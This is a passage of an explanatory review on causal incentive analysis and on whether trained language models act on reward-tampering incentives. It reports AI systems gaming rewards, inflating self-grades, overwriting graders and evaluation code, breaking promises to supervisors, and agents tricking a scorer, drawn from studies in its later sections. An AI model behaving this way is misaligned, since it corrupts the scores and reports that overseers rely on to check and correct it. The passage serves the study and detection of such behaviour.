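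By this test, a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most reinforcement learning systems. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces generally stays fixed once training ends.

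The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally and break ties consistently, and experimenters must be able to give each variable any mechanism they like. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a diagram contains a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision, because its makers would have produced a different one for a different temperature scale.

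### Internals or behaviour

Whether a diagram shows an incentive to fool an interpretability tool depends on which variable is the decision. The network's internals $N$ produce the behaviour $B$, and the tool's interpretation $I$ also depends on them:

$$N \to B \to F \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \to I \to F,$$

where $F$ is the feedback. If the modeller treats behaviour as the decision instead of the internals, no path leads from the decision to the interpretation, and the incentive disappears from the diagram.

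Ward and colleagues settle this by asking what retraining would change. If raters had rewarded different behaviour, training would have produced different internals (weights and activations), but how internals give rise to behaviour would have stayed the same. The raters' feedback policy therefore has an arrow to the mechanism of the internals but not to the mechanism of the behaviour. With these variables in the diagram, only the internals can be a decision.

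As with the thermometer, leaving the internals out of the diagram changes which variable counts as the decision. The mechanism of the behaviour is then the network's whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Training changes that mapping, so behaviour becomes the decision. This diagram may be adequate for studying raters who see only the outputs, but it can't show an incentive to mislead an interpretability tool.

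### The same diagram with different incentives

The redesigned recommender, whose reward is predicted clicks, has an incentive to change opinions if the predictions include the posts' effect on those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the recommender's diagram looks the same whether or not the predictions include this effect, but that mechanism nodes show the difference.

Suppose the designers trained the click model on records of users whom the posts had already influenced. With the click rates from the earlier example, the model would predict 0.70 for the polarising post and 0.50 for the apolitical one, so the recommender would show the polarising post. If users' opinions had not responded to posts, the records would have given 0.40 and 0.50, and the recommender would have shown the apolitical post. Its policy therefore depends on how people react to its posts, along the path

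$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D,$$

where $H_2$ is the user's influenced opinion and $U$ the predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. Predictions that excluded the posts' influence would not create the first arrow.

They conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision's has incoming arrows. This assumption is often reasonable for physical processes, but it is less safe for a reward model trained on human data, because a change in how people respond can also change the reward model.

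### An incentive that neither part has

*Actor-critic* algorithms, a common kind of reinforcement learning, split the agent in two. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a one-step version, the actor's action $A$ affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic outputs a list of predictions $Q$, and $Y$ is its prediction for the chosen action. The actor maximises $Y$, while the critic maximises $W = -(R-Y)^2$, so it does best by predicting accurately. The paths are

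$$A \to S \to R \to W, \qquad A \to Y \to W, \qquad Q \to Y \to W.$$

The actor has no control incentive on the state, because no path leads from the state to $Y$. The critic has none either, because its predictions affect the state only through the actor's choice of policy, and this diagram has no arrow for that influence. Yet the system as a whole chooses actions for their effect on the state.

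Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is a choice of post and the state is whether the user is polarised. Polarised users click 70% of the time and neutral users 40%. The polarising post polarises 90% of users and the apolitical post 20%:

| Post | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|
| Apolitical | $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.46$ |
| Polarising | $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.67$ |

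The actor shows the polarising post. If the two posts swapped their effects on users, the critic would learn to swap its predictions and the actor would switch posts. If the critic's predictions were held fixed, the actor would keep showing the same post.

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in 2019 because of a diagram that treated the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. Their test identifies both as agents with different utilities, so the single-agent criterion does not apply. They also suggest a coarser diagram, $A \to S \to R$, in which one agent maximises the reward and has a control incentive on the state.

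They did not explain why the coarser diagram was legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the missing argument using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Let $m$ be a change to some mechanisms in the detailed model, $\omega$ the rule that translates it into a change in the coarse model, and $\tau$ the rule that translates the variables. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if

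$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \mathrm{do}(m)\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}\big(V^* \mid \mathrm{do}(\omega(m))\big)$$

for every change that $\omega$ can translate. In other words, the coarse model must correctly predict how the system will adapt as well as what it does now.

The translation of the actor-critic system keeps only the action, state and reward. An accurate critic predicts the expected reward of each of the two actions, so the actor compares the same two numbers as a single agent that maximises reward. The chosen action is therefore the same in both models, however the state and reward mechanisms change. This requires the critic to be accurate about both actions, including the one the actor does not take. The framework describes agents that have settled into stable policies and does not cover their behaviour during learning.

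### When several agents act as one

A group may therefore have a control incentive that checking each member separately would miss. But sharing a reward does not by itself turn several agents into one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, they would act as one agent.

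In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a robot share a reward, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues wrongly assigns all their decisions to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues recognise this error and hope to correct it.

Jørgensen and colleagues tested how closely a group resembles a single agent by simulating 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, the single-agent model's error was 88.6% lower than the error from always predicting the original result. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9.3% higher. How well the single-agent model works therefore depends on how the group combines its members' choices.

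They also prove a condition under which no new agent can emerge. If the translation preserves all the information in its inputs, and none of the mechanisms that make up a part of the coarse model respond to changes elsewhere, that part can't be an agent in any meaningful sense. A designer could use this to rule out a hidden agent among fixed components, but not among components that train on one another's outputs.

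### What the agent has learned

A control incentive exists in the designer's diagram, but the agent acts on what it has learned. It may have missed a path in the diagram or found one the designer left out, such as the one through the shared file system.

Two theorems suggest that capable agents must learn a good deal about such paths. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses nearly optimally after a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The model is reconstructed by varying the environment and noting when the agent's decision changes. It is more accurate when the agent's choices are closer to optimal.

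The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes, and at least some of them must alter which decision is best. It also assumes that the decision does not influence any other variable that affects utility. This holds for a system that predicts the weather, but not for a recommender whose posts change opinions. The theorem therefore does not cover the paths that create control incentives.

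Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt extended this line of work in 2025 to agents whose actions change the state of the world. They prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. Suppose a button works 70% of the time, and an agent can aim for either more than $k$ successes in 100 presses or at most $k$. The agent will switch from the first goal to the second as $k$ rises past about 70, so an observer can estimate the success rate it has learned from the point where it switches. The longer the goals an agent can achieve and the less often it fails, the more accurate its model is guaranteed to be. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not learn such a model.

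This result assumes that the agent sees the full state of a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, where every state is reachable from every other. It covers agents that can pursue many different goals, so it does not show that a recommender trained only to maximise clicks has learned a model of how it changes people. Ward and colleagues leave open how to combine behavioural experiments with interpretability to identify the causal model a particular agent uses.

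## Whether trained language models act on these incentives

A language model that could gain by tampering with its grader may never learn to do so, and a model that does tamper may have no interest in reward. In the earlier example of a coding test with the path program → grader → score, three claims about the model need different evidence:

| Claim | In this example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
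| Incentive | Overwriting the grader raises the score | Work out the best policy with and without the path |
| Behaviour | The trained model overwrites the grader | Train models with and without the path and compare them |
| Motive | The model overwrites the grader because it expects a higher score | Change what the model believes about the score and see whether it acts differently |

Training could have reinforced overwriting the grader as a habit. A model with this habit would go on overwriting the old grader even after being shown that its score now came from another computer, whereas a model acting to get a high score would stop.

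### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one of them.

The argument starts from the fact that policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. For example, a person might press a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens computations about them. Later the robot works out that the button delivers the reward. Pressing it would make the robot press it more often in future, but its training has given it no reason to want that. If the robot cares about tidying, it even has a reason not to press the button,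 because doing so would turn it into an agent that no longer tidies.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

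Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that if people learned this way, everyone would end up crossing the world to take a highly rewarding drug they had never tried. The proofs assume very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The essay covers policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, and it leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because pretraining includes text about rewards and graders, so the model may already produce reasoning about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

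### Optimal policies and trained ones

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replies that a model that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is more plausible if the reward often differs slightly from what the task calls for. For example, if a rater prefers a flattering answer to a better one in 1 case out of 20, a model that predicts the rater's choice will get more reward than one that just tries to answer well.

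Steve Byrnes responds that training may not select a policy just because it earns slightly more reward, since other features of training, such as regularisation, can favour one that earns slightly less. Richard Ngo suggests that agents may learn other goals before training gets close to the optimal policy, and asks why the optimal policy should be the most important case.

Incentive analysis is about that case and does not address a trained model's goals. Turner's objection therefore does not refute the incentive claim. It applies to inferring motive from incentive, which assumes that the quantity in the diamond during training is also the trained model's goal.

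The objection doesn't rule out tampering either. If a model happens to overwrite its grader while exploring and gets a high score, training will make it more likely to do so again, whatever its goals were. Turner accepts this possibility and advises keeping the reward button away from an AI system until the system can understand the effects of pressing it.

### Models that grade their own work

The simplest way to tamper with a measurement is to report a false one. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward.

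Their theory covers an agent that can take a manipulating action at any time for the maximum reward of 1, while doing the task earns an average of at most $r<1$ per step. Each later reward counts for a factor $\gamma$ less than the one before. Manipulating at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing the task for one step and then acting optimally is worth at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

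$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r>0,$$

so the optimal policy always manipulates. This establishes the incentive but not that training will find the policy.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. The tasks were classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward, which creates the path decision → grade → reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external score. The two conditions differ only in the arrow from grade to reward, so comparing them is close to a direct test of that arrow's effect.

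On summaries, the average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05. A control model that never graded itself scored about 0.20.

The results support the behaviour claim, because removing the arrow reduced the inflation. But on summarisation, more than half of the inflation remained when the grade no longer affected the reward. Africa and Ting attribute this remainder to overconfidence. The external score may also be partly responsible, since it measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference, and a good summary in different words can score poorly. On arithmetic and film reviews, models whose grades didn't affect their reward showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

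When the grade was the reward, inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarising make manipulation more attractive. An easy task also leaves less room for inflation, because the grade of a model that is right 80% of the time can't exceed its accuracy by more than 0.20.

Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so Mistral may have just kept an arithmetic ability it had before training. This explanation is simpler than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward. The results also don't show that Mistral inflated its grades in order to get reward, because REINFORCE makes high grades more likely whether or not the model represents the link between grades and reward.

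### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned DeepMind's safety gridworlds into text and had language models play them. Each of these environments has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. Three of the environments test different routes to reward:

- In Boat Race, the agent gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. It can instead step on and off one tile. This is specification gaming along the ordinary path $A \to S \to R$.
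- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered, which is the observation-tampering path $A \to \Theta^O \to O \to R$.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the games, for 100 episodes each. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward. Some of the average scores were:

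| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Off-switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

They conclude that specification gaming appears without any training on the task. The scores are evidence of unintended behaviour but not of a response to an incentive, because the games' rewards were neither used to train the models nor mentioned in the prompts. One definition of reward hacking in *Confusion around the term reward hacking* would exclude this behaviour, because it covers only behaviour that earns high reward from the function used to train the model.

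Individual results support this reading. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, although this incurred a penalty about half the time when the supervisor could appear. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells and earned less observed reward than the model that completed laps. When the prompt told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so much of its failure came from misunderstanding the task.

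A model can also behave safely by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did not resist the off-switch, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. After the tile shut it down, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

To test models that had an incentive, Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. After training on Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. On Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 by going back and forth over one tile, while their hidden reward ended near 0. Before training, all four models had done badly on both rewards,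 with no such gap between the two.

This supports the behaviour claim, since the gap appeared only with training on the flawed reward. But the incentive does not fully explain the Boat Race result, because going back and forth earned no more than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned by completing laps. The trained models settled on going back and forth because they found it at once and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Limited exploration kept them from finding the intended behaviour, whereas in Turner's argument it keeps agents away from the reward button.

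Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding randomness in their choices. None of these fixed the problem. In Absent Supervisor, the prompt to explore delayed the model's discovery of the shortcut, but once the model found it, training settled on the same policy as before.

### Editing the code that keeps the score

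Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of direct reward tampering. They trained models on gameable tasks, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. This created an incentive to tamper, because a causal path ran from the model's edit through the reward function to the reward. The models rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, so they rarely acted on the incentive.

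Systems that rewrite their own software offer a less artificial setting. A self-improving agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that calls the model, runs its tools, tests the results and records the scores. The system changes the harness, tests the new version and keeps the versions that do well. If a change can reach the scoring code, the path is

edit → evaluation code → recorded score → selection.

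One edit that Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, use as an illustration overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it. They looked for such edits in the published records of four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated-research system. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the auditing:

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
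|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

Some findings persisted through most of a run. In HyperAgents and DGM, edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The best agents contained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM.

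These rates depend on how reliable the auditor is. To measure this, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real changes, one that tampered and one that served the same apparent purpose legitimately. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the legitimate ones. If its errors on ordinary edits were independent and occurred at that same 6.3% rate, it would wrongly flag at least one edit in about 48% of iterations with ten harmless edits. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because the planted legitimate edits were designed to resemble tampering.

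Wang and colleagues also use "tampering" broadly, to include exceeding access permissions and recording the wrong source for a result. They label edits regardless of the model's intent or whether the edit helped the new version. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, but in ADAS the largest group, 42%, concerned how the system ran its agents. The audit provides some evidence that models make edits of the kind the selection process could reward, but it doesn't establish their motives or show that they make the edits because of that incentive. An accidental bug that raises the recorded score would survive selection as easily as a deliberate one, much as population-based training in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues favoured learners whose actions happened to increase later rewards.

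### Changing what a model believes about reward

A test of motive has to change what the model expects to be rewarded while keeping the task the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this by training a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what a grader prefers. It uses documents rather than stating the preference in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

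The documents describe two parties with opposite preferences. If they said only that the grader likes a certain coding style, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users like it too. So one copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and the user prefers the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use $f$, the measure of reward-seeking is

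$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R_1-\operatorname{logit}R_2,\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. In causal terms, the experiment intervenes on the model's belief about the reward function and tests whether that belief affects its decision.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party that the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests when the user and the grader conflicted. Gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before this training.

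They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference between them changed much less over training. The increase in siding with the grader is therefore unlikely to be due only to later checkpoints learning more from the documents. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

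The most striking results come from a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its work only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$, from these rates |
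|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the gap comes from the belief that honesty is rewarded, which made the model keep the promise more often. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

These results support a claim about motive in a broad sense, because the late checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader will reward. The experiments don't test whether a model would tamper with the grader. They also don't offer the choice in Turner's definition, because when the grader rewards finishing the task, the model can't get reward without finishing it. Højmark and colleagues adopt Turner's point that a model can reliably earn reward without representing it. They call a model reward-seeking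 only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files, so they had acted on the path program → grader → score. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Two models can therefore learn the same hack but differ greatly in how much they respond to beliefs about reward. The comparison may understate Kimi's response, because the documents described an OpenAI grader, which may have less influence on another company's model. But Redwood's researchers had also noticed more explicit reasoning about reward in gpt-oss-120b.

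The method has other weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean only that the model had not adopted the beliefs. Training on the documents might also change more than the intended belief. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

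Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Because this experiment intervened on the model's computation, it provides more direct evidence about motive than a transcript in which a model mentions its grader.

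METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

A model may seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues cannot tell these apart, because both kinds of model do what they believe the grader wants while it is watching. If the grader lost its power over them, a model that valued approval for its own sake might still try to please it, but one that sought approval only to protect another goal would have no reason to.
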